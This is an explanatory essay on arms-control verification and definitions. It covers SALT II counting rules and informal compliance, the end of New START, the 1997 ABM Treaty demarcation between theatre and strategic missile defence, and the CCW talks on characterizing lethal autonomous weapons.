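Each country could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile counted as a new type if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The permitted new missile then had to stay within 5 per cent of the dimensions and weights reached by its 25th launch, or by the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. This stopped a government from developing a series of different missiles under the one permitted type. For silos, the negotiators replaced the old allowance with a maximum increase in volume of 32 per cent,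 which is about what results from widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it.

Satellites could not see inside a missile, so the negotiators counted by type. Once a country had tested a missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every launcher of a type that had held or fired such a missile counted as a MIRV launcher. Because the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk looked much alike from above, the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as MIRV launchers, although some held missiles without MIRVs. These rules overstated some forces, but both sides could apply them with satellites alone.

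One aircraft, the Soviet bomber known in the West as Backfire, remained outside the counting rules, although it might have been able to reach the United States, particularly if it refuelled in flight. Counting it would have used up part of the Soviet ceiling. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement that it was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range, and he confirmed that production would stay at no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to the treaty. Unlike the American statement on heavy missiles in 1972, this statement came from the side that would have to comply with it.

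### Why the Senate never voted

SALT II had many opponents in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 9 votes to 6 in November 1979, but the Armed Services Committee considered important parts unequal and unverifiable. The United States had also lost listening posts in the Iranian revolution that it used to monitor Soviet missile tests. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay its debate. Ronald Reagan later claimed that the treaty had been heading for defeat anyway, and he may have been right, but the Senate never voted on it.

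Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in May 1982 he promised not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Signing had also bound both countries not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) notes. This duty had probably ended for the United States by 1982, because Reagan had no plan to seek ratification. That left a political commitment, the term Reagan used when he accused the Soviet Union of breaking it.

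### What each side kept, and the cuts nobody made

If the treaty had entered into force, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy or dismantle 104 launchers and bombers to reach 2,400 and another 150 to reach 2,250. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* put the total at about 300. The same article counted about 2,150 American systems in service and so predicted that the United States could add weapons. The official American total was 2,283, probably because the treaty would also have counted aircraft in storage. That total would also have had to fall slightly.

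The Soviet Union did not make the cuts SALT II called for. The timetable for dismantling depended on the treaty's entry into force, and a promise not to undercut a treaty is hard to read as a promise to carry out its reductions. American officials came to treat the Soviet total of 2,504 at signature as the working ceiling, so in this respect the unratified treaty operated as a freeze. They later accused the Soviet Union of slightly exceeding that total.

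The ceilings on MIRVs had more effect because both countries were building towards them. An American submarine counted towards the limit from the start of its sea trials. Each new Trident submarine had 24 launch tubes, and the older Poseidons had 16. Adding six Tridents to the 1,046 launchers of 1979 gives a total of 1,190. A seventh would have raised it to 1,214, above the limit of 1,200. In June 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle a Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, which reduced the total to 1,198. The Los Angeles Times' *President Criticized, Praised for Compliance on SALT* reported that he had been expected to do something tougher after four years of complaints about Soviet cheating.

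The Soviet Union retired weapons as well. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Reagan's national security adviser acknowledged the Soviets had dismantled the launch tubes of some submarines and put the boats to other uses. By 1986 Soviet forces were within a few launchers of the limits of 820 and 1,200. This suggests the ceilings affected Soviet planning, although Soviet negotiators may have accepted those numbers because they matched what the military already intended to build.

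### The SS-25 and coded test data

The Soviet Union used its one permitted new type for the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile. It then tested the SS-25, a mobile, single-warhead missile, and described it as a modernised version of the 1960s SS-13. Both the SS-25 and the SS-13 had three stages and solid fuel, so the dispute was about the 5 per cent rule. The United States claimed that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than the rule allowed. The Soviet Union replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight.

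American officials also cited a rule about missiles of existing types that carried one warhead and a device for aiming it. The warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that a government could not test a missile with one warhead while leaving room for several. By the American estimate, the SS-25's warhead made up less than half, so the missile broke this rule if it was an existing type and another rule if it was a new one.

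Later evidence favours the American side. When the two countries exchanged data for the 1991 START treaty, they listed a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. The 5 per cent rule would have allowed an increase of only 30 kilograms. START measured throw-weight a little differently, but that probably does not explain such a large gap. During the 1980s, however, outsiders had no agreed figure for either missile, and the United States could not publish its full evidence without exposing its intelligence methods.

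Much of that evidence came from telemetry, the radio signals that a missile transmits about its performance during a test. Analysts can use them to work out how fast a missile accelerates and how much it carries. The negotiators had agreed that each side could encrypt its telemetry, except where doing so "impedes verification of compliance" with the treaty. As Soviet encryption increased, the United States called it a violation. Proving this would have required the United States to say which signals it needed, which would have told the Soviet Union which ones to hide. The dispute over yields from nuclear tests was about how to interpret signals that anyone could record, whereas here the Soviet Union could withhold the signals. The agreed wording also left it to judge how much the other side needed.

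The United States was also considering encrypting its telemetry. In May 1986 Reagan secretly ordered the Defense Department to preserve that option, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227*. The directive exempted the Trident D-5 submarine missile and forbade any public statement about the plan.

### The decision to leave

SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. For most of 1986, the United States was observing the limits of a treaty that had never been in force and whose planned term had ended. On 27 May, Reagan announced that he would no longer base American forces on the SALT limits. He still retired two more Poseidon submarines that summer, because refuelling them was not worth the cost. This kept the United States within the treaty's limits until the air force fitted cruise missiles to its 131st B-52 bomber.

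SALT II set a combined ceiling of 1,320 on MIRV launchers and bombers carrying cruise missiles. An eighth Trident submarine raised the estimated number of US MIRV launchers from 1,198 to 1,222, and retiring two Poseidon submarines lowered it to 1,190, which left room for 130 of the bombers. The air force put a 131st into service on 28 November 1986, and the United States dismantled nothing to compensate. The one-aircraft excess had little military importance, but both governments could recognise it immediately.

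Reagan justified leaving the treaty partly by citing Soviet cheating (Reagan Library, 1986). The previous year he had complained of "a double standard that amounts to unilateral treaty compliance" (Reagan Library, 1985). The Soviet Union had continued to deploy the SS-25 and encrypt telemetry, and he saw no reason for the United States alone to follow the rules. He also thought the treaty was wrong to focus on capping launchers, because the number of warheads on Soviet ballistic missiles had risen from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 since 1979. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, argued that the treaty had done little to slow the growth of Soviet forces.

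Supporters of the treaty answered that the Soviet Union had stayed within its main numerical limits and had scrapped older missiles to do so. Soviet factories were already producing several types of missile, so the country could probably have expanded its arsenal faster than the United States if both abandoned the ceilings. The treaty also limited each SS-18 to ten warheads, although many American analysts believed the missile had room for more. In *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, the Heritage Foundation gave Reagan options that included a middle course of answering each Soviet violation in proportion while still observing the other provisions.

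The critics were right that SALT II's cap on launchers allowed the number of warheads to grow. This was a flaw in counting launchers, and ratification would not have corrected it. But abandoning the limits did not reverse the Soviet deployment of the SS-25 or end the encryption of missile test data either. Reagan himself had called the SS-25 violation irreversible. The stronger reason for leaving was that repeated complaints with no consequence might have encouraged further violations, while the stronger reason for staying was that the ceilings restrained the Soviet Union in the categories where it was most able to build.

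No rapid build-up followed. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that two days after Reagan's announcement in May, the Soviet Union proposed 50 per cent cuts in offensive weapons if the United States would extend its commitment to the ABM Treaty, and that it elaborated the proposal in June. After the 131st bomber entered service, the Soviet government said it would keep to the SALT limits for the time being. Reagan had also promised that the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic-missile warheads than the Soviet Union. This limit was looser than the old one because it changed with Soviet forces and depended on American estimates of them. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* concludes that the Interim Agreement and the unratified SALT II bridged the period until the START treaties of the early 1990s. Improving relations under Mikhail Gorbachev probably did as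 much as these agreements to prevent an arms race after 1986.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit their long-range nuclear forces. Each side could have 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, and the two governments exchanged detailed data twice a year. The treaty allowed a single extension, which the parties used in 2021, so it had to end on 5 February 2026.

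Most of New START's verification had stopped well before then. The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to its numerical limits. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the previous year and might have exceeded it slightly at times. The department could not be more precise without the treaty's data exchanges and inspections.

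On 22 September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but his government did not formally accept. When the treaty ended, he called it badly negotiated and said he wanted a new one.

Accounts differ on whether the two governments nevertheless reached an informal understanding. Two days after the treaty expired, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis cited an Axios report in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). According to that report, Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff had made a handshake deal with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi for both countries to stay within the limits for six months while they discussed a successor. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in October 2026 that the two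 countries had had no treaty limits on their arsenals, no tacit understandings and no talks on new agreements since 5 February. It said Washington had shown no interest in Putin's offer because it did not want to restrict its forces while China was expanding its own.

Both accounts could be partly true if the envoys reached an understanding that their leaders never approved. A six-month deal would also have run out in August, but that does not fully reconcile the accounts, because Kommersant reported that there had been no understanding since the treaty expired. Kommersant had already reported in August that Washington had refused to extend the limits. Neither government is known to have published terms or confirmed a joint commitment, so the handshake deal remains unconfirmed. Even as reported, it had no agreed definitions or verification.

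### Keeping the numbers without the rules

A government that promises to stay below 1,550 warheads still has to decide what to count. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 cruise missiles. A government using that rule and a rival counting actual weapons could reach very different totals for the same forces. Governments can also disagree about which missiles count. Moscow describes its Oreshnik missile as intermediate-range, but Lewis argued that its deployment in Belarus violated New START, which covered intercontinental missiles. Without a treaty, Russia and the United States have no agreed procedure for settling such disputes.

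Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, so each side can make a reasonable estimate of the other's launchers, but satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Under New START, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check how many it carried. Now a navy could add warheads when a submarine returns to port. A submarine with 20 missiles that went from four warheads on each to eight would carry 80 more and look the same at sea. Lewis thought the United States might do this, and that Russia would not know if it did. He also noted that the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its missile submarines to comply with the treaty, apparently reversibly.

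SALT II never entered into force, but it was better suited to informal observance than New START. Its negotiators assumed there would be no inspections, so they chose limits that satellites could mostly check and wrote counting rules that both governments could keep using after Washington failed to ratify the treaty. New START counted the actual warheads on missiles, which was closer to what the parties cared about but depended much more on inspections. When inspections ended, its warhead limit became far harder to check.

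### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump wanted any new limits to include China, which has consistently refused to join three-way reduction talks, saying that its arsenal is much smaller. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes their agreement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev used in 1985. The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but gave no date.

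The declaration set no ceiling on warheads or launchers. It also contained no specific reductions or timetable for negotiating them, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but called for "action on disarmament diplomacy". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would keep in contact. Putin told reporters that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

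## Separating strategic from theatre missile defence

The SALT agreements limited launchers and bombers, which satellites could mostly count. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was also meant to limit what other weapons could do. Its main purpose was to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against strategic missiles, the long-range missiles each had aimed at the other. Many officials believed that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

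The numerical limits did not apply to defences against aircraft or theatre missiles, which are shorter-range missiles for use within one region. A government could have exploited this by building a defence against strategic missiles and calling it air defence. Both countries therefore agreed in Article VI not to give their other missiles, launchers and radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the treaty defined neither "strategic ballistic missiles" nor "tested in an ABM mode". The treaty also did not define how much capability was too much.

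### Why the boundary is hard to draw

A missile has to fly faster to travel further. If it takes the most economical path, and one ignores air resistance and the height at which its engine stops, its top speed *v* is given by

v² = gR × 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *R* is the Earth's radius, and φ is the missile's range divided by *R*, in radians. The formula gives about 3.5 kilometres per second for a range of 1,400 kilometres, 5.2 for 3,500 and 7.2 for 10,000. Speed rises smoothly with range, so there is no natural point at which a theatre missile becomes a strategic one.

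A defence's capability also depends on several parts working together. Suppose an interceptor flies at 2.8 kilometres per second, the reported speed of the US Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), and takes off 20 seconds after a radar detects a warhead heading straight for the launcher. The table shows how far from the launcher the interceptor would meet the warhead, ignoring gravity and the interceptor's acceleration time.

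| Distance at which the radar detects the warhead | Meeting point, warhead at 5 km/s | Meeting point, warhead at 7 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| 250 km | 54 km | 31 km |
| 500 km | 144 km | 103 km |
| 1,000 km | 323 km | 246 km |

A strategic warhead's higher speed reduces an interceptor's reach but does not eliminate it, and earlier detection can more than offset the loss. A satellite or a distant radar could provide that warning if the defence had software to use the data, and the interceptor and launcher would look the same from outside. But strategic warheads are usually small and hard for radar to detect, and they may travel among decoys. Engineers who make different assumptions about detection can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same interceptor could stop a strategic warhead.

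### The first yardsticks

During the Senate's debate on the treaty in 1972, John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, testified that a test should not count as an ABM test if the target flew no faster than 2 kilometres per second and the interceptor met it no higher than 40 kilometres. Another account gives the speed as 2 to 4 kilometres per second. Officials came to call these informal limits the "Foster Box". A missile with a top speed of 2 kilometres per second can travel only about 400 kilometres, so the box left a wide margin below any strategic missile. The Pentagon treated a test outside the box as a reason for further review, not as a violation, and the Soviet Union never agreed to the limits.

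The United States also issued its own definition when it signed the treaty. It would consider an interceptor to have been tested in an ABM mode if the target followed the path of a strategic missile, if the test accompanied an ABM test at the same test range, or if the interceptor flew higher than an air-defence missile needed to. As with heavy missiles in the SALT talks, Washington informed the other side of what it would object to without binding anyone.

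The two governments agreed on a definition in 1978 through the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that dealt with questions about the treaty. Under its *Agreed Statement*, an ABM interceptor counted as tested in an ABM mode if an ABM radar guided it against a strategic missile, whether or not it hit. A test target counted as strategic if it flew like a strategic missile over the part of its path that mattered to the test. The statement exempted early-warning radars, and it did not treat a radar as tested in an ABM mode merely because a strategic missile crossed its field of view during normal operation.

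This definition gave no speed or range at which a target began to fly like a strategic missile. It was also partly circular, because Article II of the treaty defined ABM interceptors partly as missiles of a type tested in an ABM mode, while the 1978 statement defined such tests partly by the use of ABM interceptors and radars. A new air-defence missile with its own radar might fall outside both definitions. The parties agreed to read the statement together with Article VI, but that brought back the undefined word "capabilities". The provisions were still classified in 2000, so outsiders could not use them to check either government's claims.

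The parties found it easier to be precise when they could regulate visible conduct. The Standing Consultative Commission (1985) dealt with test ranges where air defences and ABM equipment stood close together. Each side agreed not to launch ABM interceptors from such a range, or strategic missiles towards it, while the air defences there were operating, so neither had to prove what an air-defence radar could do.

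### The 1,400-kilometre problem

The parties informally understood strategic missiles to be those limited by the Interim Agreement. For land-based missiles, that meant a range of at least 5,500 kilometres. But the agreement also covered some submarines carrying the Soviet SS-N-5, which had a range of only 1,400 kilometres. On that reading, any missile with a longer range than the SS-N-5 could count as strategic, and a defence designed to stop it could violate the treaty.

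By the 1990s the superpowers had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, but China's CSS-2 theatre missile had a range of 3,500 kilometres. Iraq had also fired dozens of shorter-range Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War, and American Patriot defences had performed poorly against them. The United States wanted better theatre defences and did not want the limits on them to be based on the performance of a retired Soviet missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* had already called for an updated distinction between strategic and theatre defences, warning that the unclear one could block THAAD.

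Talks began in late 1993. The United States proposed that an interceptor should fall under the treaty only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometres per second. That would permit defences against the CSS-2, which reportedly reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 kilometres per second. Russia proposed a limit of 3 kilometres per second for both target and interceptor speeds. It also wanted limits on the number and location of theatre defences and on the power of their radars, because it feared that the United States could use these defences against Russian missiles.

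THAAD would have met the proposed interceptor speed limit, but two US Navy designs, with speeds of 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second, would not have. The United States rejected the limit, and the negotiators eventually applied different rules to interceptors above and below 3 kilometres per second. As with the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests, the weapons that one side already planned to build strongly influenced the number.

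### The New York agreements of 1997

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the resulting agreements in New York on 26 September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covered slower interceptors based on land, at sea or in the air. It "deemed" a system compliant if, during tests, the interceptor never exceeded 3 kilometres per second, the target never exceeded 5 kilometres per second, and the target's range was no more than 3,500 kilometres.

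The word "deemed" meant that the parties had to treat the system as useless against strategic missiles if its tests stayed within the three limits, whether or not they agreed that it was. The limits on target speed and range described nearly the same missile if it flew on an energy-efficient path, but the speed limit also covered targets fired steeply upwards, which could fall very fast without travelling far.

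The parties added counting rules. Once a country had tested a missile against a ballistic target, that missile counted as an interceptor in every launch. The parties agreed to measure speeds relative to the Earth's surface. Because the surface moves at up to 0.46 kilometres per second as the planet turns, two governments could otherwise have disagreed about whether the same target exceeded the limit. The parties also agreed to treat every space-based interceptor as faster than 3 kilometres per second.

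Negotiators disagreed about faster interceptors until Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Helsinki in March 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) applied the same target limits to these interceptors and banned space-based interceptors for theatre defence. Meeting these conditions did not automatically make a system compliant, so each government still had to judge its own faster systems under Article VI and the 1978 definition, and discuss any concerns the others raised.

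The parties settled the rules for slower interceptors but postponed the dispute over faster ones, which worried Russia more. Russia had wanted firm limits on interceptor speed, but each of the five countries agreed only to report every year whether it planned to develop interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 at sea. In 1997 all five said they had no such plans, but they could change their answers. The Clinton administration insisted that the duty to consult gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers believed that the United States needed Russia's agreement before deploying a faster system.

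### Demonstrated and inherent capability

The United States wanted to judge a defence by its demonstrated capability, meaning what it had done in tests. Russia also wanted to count inherent capability, meaning what the design would allow, even if untested. The 1997 agreements mostly followed the American approach. They even defined an interceptor's speed as its "maximum demonstrated" speed, according to the US fact sheet *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997). An interceptor that could reach 4 kilometres per second but had never flown faster than 2.9 would have counted as slow.

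The main advantage of this approach is that other countries can observe tests. Payne, Blagovolin and colleagues (1994), in *Proliferation, Potential TMD Roles, Demarcation and ABM Treaty Compatibility*, argued that it suited a treaty that relied on national technical means. They also accused American critics of inconsistency. In the 1970s, when some officials feared that the Soviet Union could upgrade its air-defence missiles, these critics had asked whether tests had clearly shown that the missiles could stop strategic missiles. The Pentagon's missile-defence organisation funded the study, but its point about observation does not depend on who funded it.

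A standard based on demonstrated capability does not cover capabilities that a government chooses not to test. Engineers could test an interceptor against slow targets, simulate its performance against fast ones, and later connect it to a better sensor. *Highly capable theater missile defenses and the ABM Treaty* (Gronlund, Lewis and colleagues, 1994), as summarised by the Congressional Research Service, also argues that a defence that worked against targets at 5 kilometres per second would keep much of its effectiveness at 7, because performance declines gradually. In the simple calculation above, the interceptor's reach likewise falls by less than a third with detection at 500 kilometres.

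A test based on inherent capability would cover such a system, but it could also cover one that would fail in practice. Payne and colleagues objected to critics' estimates of the area a battery could defend, because the results depended heavily on conditions that nobody could control. In their view, THAAD had "little or no capability to defend itself" against a modern strategic missile, let alone defend the United States. To make a reliable estimate, a foreign government would also need secret data on radars and software. Many good air defences have some theoretical chance against a strategic warhead, so a strict rule might have banned systems the treaty was meant to permit.

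Both approaches leave open how much capability matters. The treaty's defenders argued that it barred giving even one interceptor the capability to stop one strategic missile. In 1997 the parties said instead that theatre defences must not pose a "realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force. A system that could stop ten warheads out of several thousand might meet the 1997 standard but still violate the treaty as its defenders read it. Russia proposed limits on numbers and locations that would have addressed this difference in scale, but the United States refused them.

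### Protection or constraint

The Clinton administration argued that the numbers strengthened the treaty by removing a source of disputes, and that exchanging data would reassure Russia. It also found that all six of its main theatre programmes could continue. Five qualified under the rules for slower interceptors, and the sixth, a faster navy system, passed the government's own review.

Some arms-control advocates thought the administration was conceding too much. *Shooting down the ABM Treaty* (1994), an article in *Arms Control Today*, accused the administration of undermining the treaty by proposing "clarifications" that would permit an extensive and highly capable defence.

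Many Republicans in Congress objected that the numbers would cripple useful defences. In January 1995, 22 senators praised the original American proposal as "clear and logical" but warned that further restrictions were extending the ABM Treaty to theatre defences. Representative Curt Weldon and others later predicted that the Pentagon would "dumb down" its systems to avoid arguments with Russia. Critics also feared that the annual statements would become bans in practice, because changing one would start a dispute.

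Some of these critics mistook the 3-kilometre-per-second line for a speed limit. The approval of all six programmes also counts against the claim that the numbers crippled existing plans. But officials could have avoided proposing a more capable system because of the numbers, and outsiders would have had little evidence of it. The critics had a stronger case about space-based interceptors, because the agreements banned them outright. The administration replied that it had no plans to build any and that nobody could distinguish a theatre version from a strategic one. A space-based interceptor that could hit a theatre missile could more easily hit a strategic missile, which spends longer above the atmosphere.

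### Ratification and withdrawal

The 1997 agreements could enter into force only together with a memorandum naming Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. The Clinton administration first argued that the memorandum did not need the Senate's consent. It also suggested that Congress had already approved the target limits of 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres, because a defence law for 1996 used the same figures. Senators disagreed, partly because they wanted a wider debate on whether to keep the treaty. They made approval of an unrelated treaty on conventional forces conditional on receiving the memorandum, and Clinton agreed to submit the whole package.

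He planned to wait until Russia's parliament approved START II, a treaty on deeper cuts in strategic weapons. It did so in April 2000, but Russia made that treaty's entry into force depend on American approval of the 1997 agreements. The administration was then seeking further changes to the ABM Treaty so that it could build a limited national defence. It never sent the package to the Senate, so the 1997 agreements never entered into force.

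Some opponents had meanwhile begun to argue that the ABM Treaty itself had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. The Heritage Foundation's *The ABM Treaty and Missile Defense* called it "now-defunct" and criticised Clinton for observing it unilaterally. President George W. Bush ended the argument by withdrawing from the treaty. He notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Days later, the United States began building a missile-defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited.

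The navy continued to develop its faster interceptor, and in November 2020 a US destroyer used a later version to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. The ship relied on tracking data from sensors elsewhere. The test only partly supports the critics' warning that a theatre defence could acquire a strategic role, because the missile was larger than the 1990s design and the navy had spent two decades improving it.

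## Human control of weapons without an agreed definition of autonomy

Governments that want to limit autonomous weapons have no measurable quantity to define them by, whereas the negotiators who tried to separate theatre from strategic missile defence could measure an interceptor's speed. They instead define the weapons by human control over the use of force, and they disagree about how much control a person needs and at what point. They have discussed the question in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

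### Why the talks use a working characterization

The United States long argued that the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons did not need a definition. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed identifying general characteristics instead. Its *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) warned against choosing characteristics to promote a ban, and noted that some delegations might be using the same term for different things. The United States has since acknowledged that the lack of agreement about which weapons were under discussion had produced "divergent perspectives about future outcomes".

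In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. In the December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), every agreed phrase was provisional until the group agreed on everything.

The text calls its description of a lethal autonomous weapon system a characterization. In a later version, quoted by Sari (2026), such a system combines one or more weapons with "functionally integrated technological components" and can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". Much of the argument in 2025 was about the verb "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A weapon must perform every listed function by itself to count,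 so adding "identify" could narrow the scope. The chair's draft at that time listed only "select and engage". He later restored "identify" and added a subparagraph to meet the objection, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

The characterization is paragraph 25 of the group's report and has three subparagraphs. Under the first, a weapon still falls under the characterization if people have set only the type of target in advance, but not if they have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets. The second covers weapons whose use damages objects or injures people without killing anyone. Under the third, the characterization does not prejudice future understandings.

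Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair recorded how the group understood the paragraph, which he called a "working characterization", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. By then the draft referred to what a system "is capable of" doing, and he said the designer's purpose and the system's primary function did not matter. This is close to the inherent-capability standard that Russia wanted for missile defences in the 1990s.

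Delegations disagreed about how exact the wording had to be before they could negotiate rules. Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight characterization first and doubted that one existed, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh added that technology might overtake what the group had already agreed. China, by contrast, would support a binding instrument only after states agree on definitions and scope. Agreeing on these first would avoid a treaty that each party reads differently, but it would also let any state delay the treaty by continuing to dispute the definition.

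### What states agreed in September and November 2026

The group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the chair had proposed stopping the clock and the meeting ended early the next morning. The group recommended that the parties endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

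Some governments had joined the consensus because the text committed them to little. Türkiye stated for the record that the characterization was descriptive and that the elements created no new legal obligations. Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that existing humanitarian law was enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report, whose final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, and to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

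The parties then met for their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

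The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, News, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. So the characterization has no legal force of its own, and the experts may still change it.

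### The American and Chinese definitions

The US Defense Department has its own definition in Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes some "fire and forget" guided missiles, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains.

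The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. In 2020 the United States gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank he has identified, but autonomous if he sends it to circle over an area and find tanks by itself.

China published a much narrower description in April 2018. Lawfare and *China's position on autonomous weapons* give its five features:

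- lethality
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effects, so that it kills and maims regardless of conditions or targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations

The 2018 paper used these criteria to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. In 2022 China applied them to a class of "unacceptable" systems that states should prohibit, leaving others open to regulation. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), reads the criteria as cumulative, so a weapon that met only four of the five would escape the ban. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Chinese delegates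 interviewed by researchers did not consider the definition narrow, because they expected weapons without any human oversight to become possible soon. Even if they are right, a weapon without oversight that could discriminate between targets would fall outside the ban.

### A loitering munition under the three approaches

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose an operator marks a zone ten kilometres across and sets the munition to look for air-defence radars. The munition selects a radar and dives into it without further approval. The operator watches on a screen and can recall it until the last few seconds. Its software does not change during the flight.

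| How the operator uses the munition | UN working characterization | Directive 3000.09 | China's five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a zone and a type of target, and can recall it | Covered | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not covered |
| Does the same, but jamming cuts the radio link | Covered | Autonomous | Not covered |
| Sends it against one radar already identified | Probably not covered | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |

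In the first case the UN and American approaches agree. The operator can intervene, but the munition can select and attack a radar if he does nothing. China's criteria exclude the munition because a person can terminate the attack through the recall link. If the link is jammed, nobody can terminate the attack, but the munition still searches only for radars and does not learn, so it lacks at least two of the five features.

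The third case is uncertain under the UN text. The munition is as capable as before, and the chair said that capability is what matters. But the exception for a specific target depends on how the munition is used, specifically on what people decided before a particular attack. A broad reading of the exception would bring the UN text close to the American practice of classifying the same missile differently from one launch to the next.

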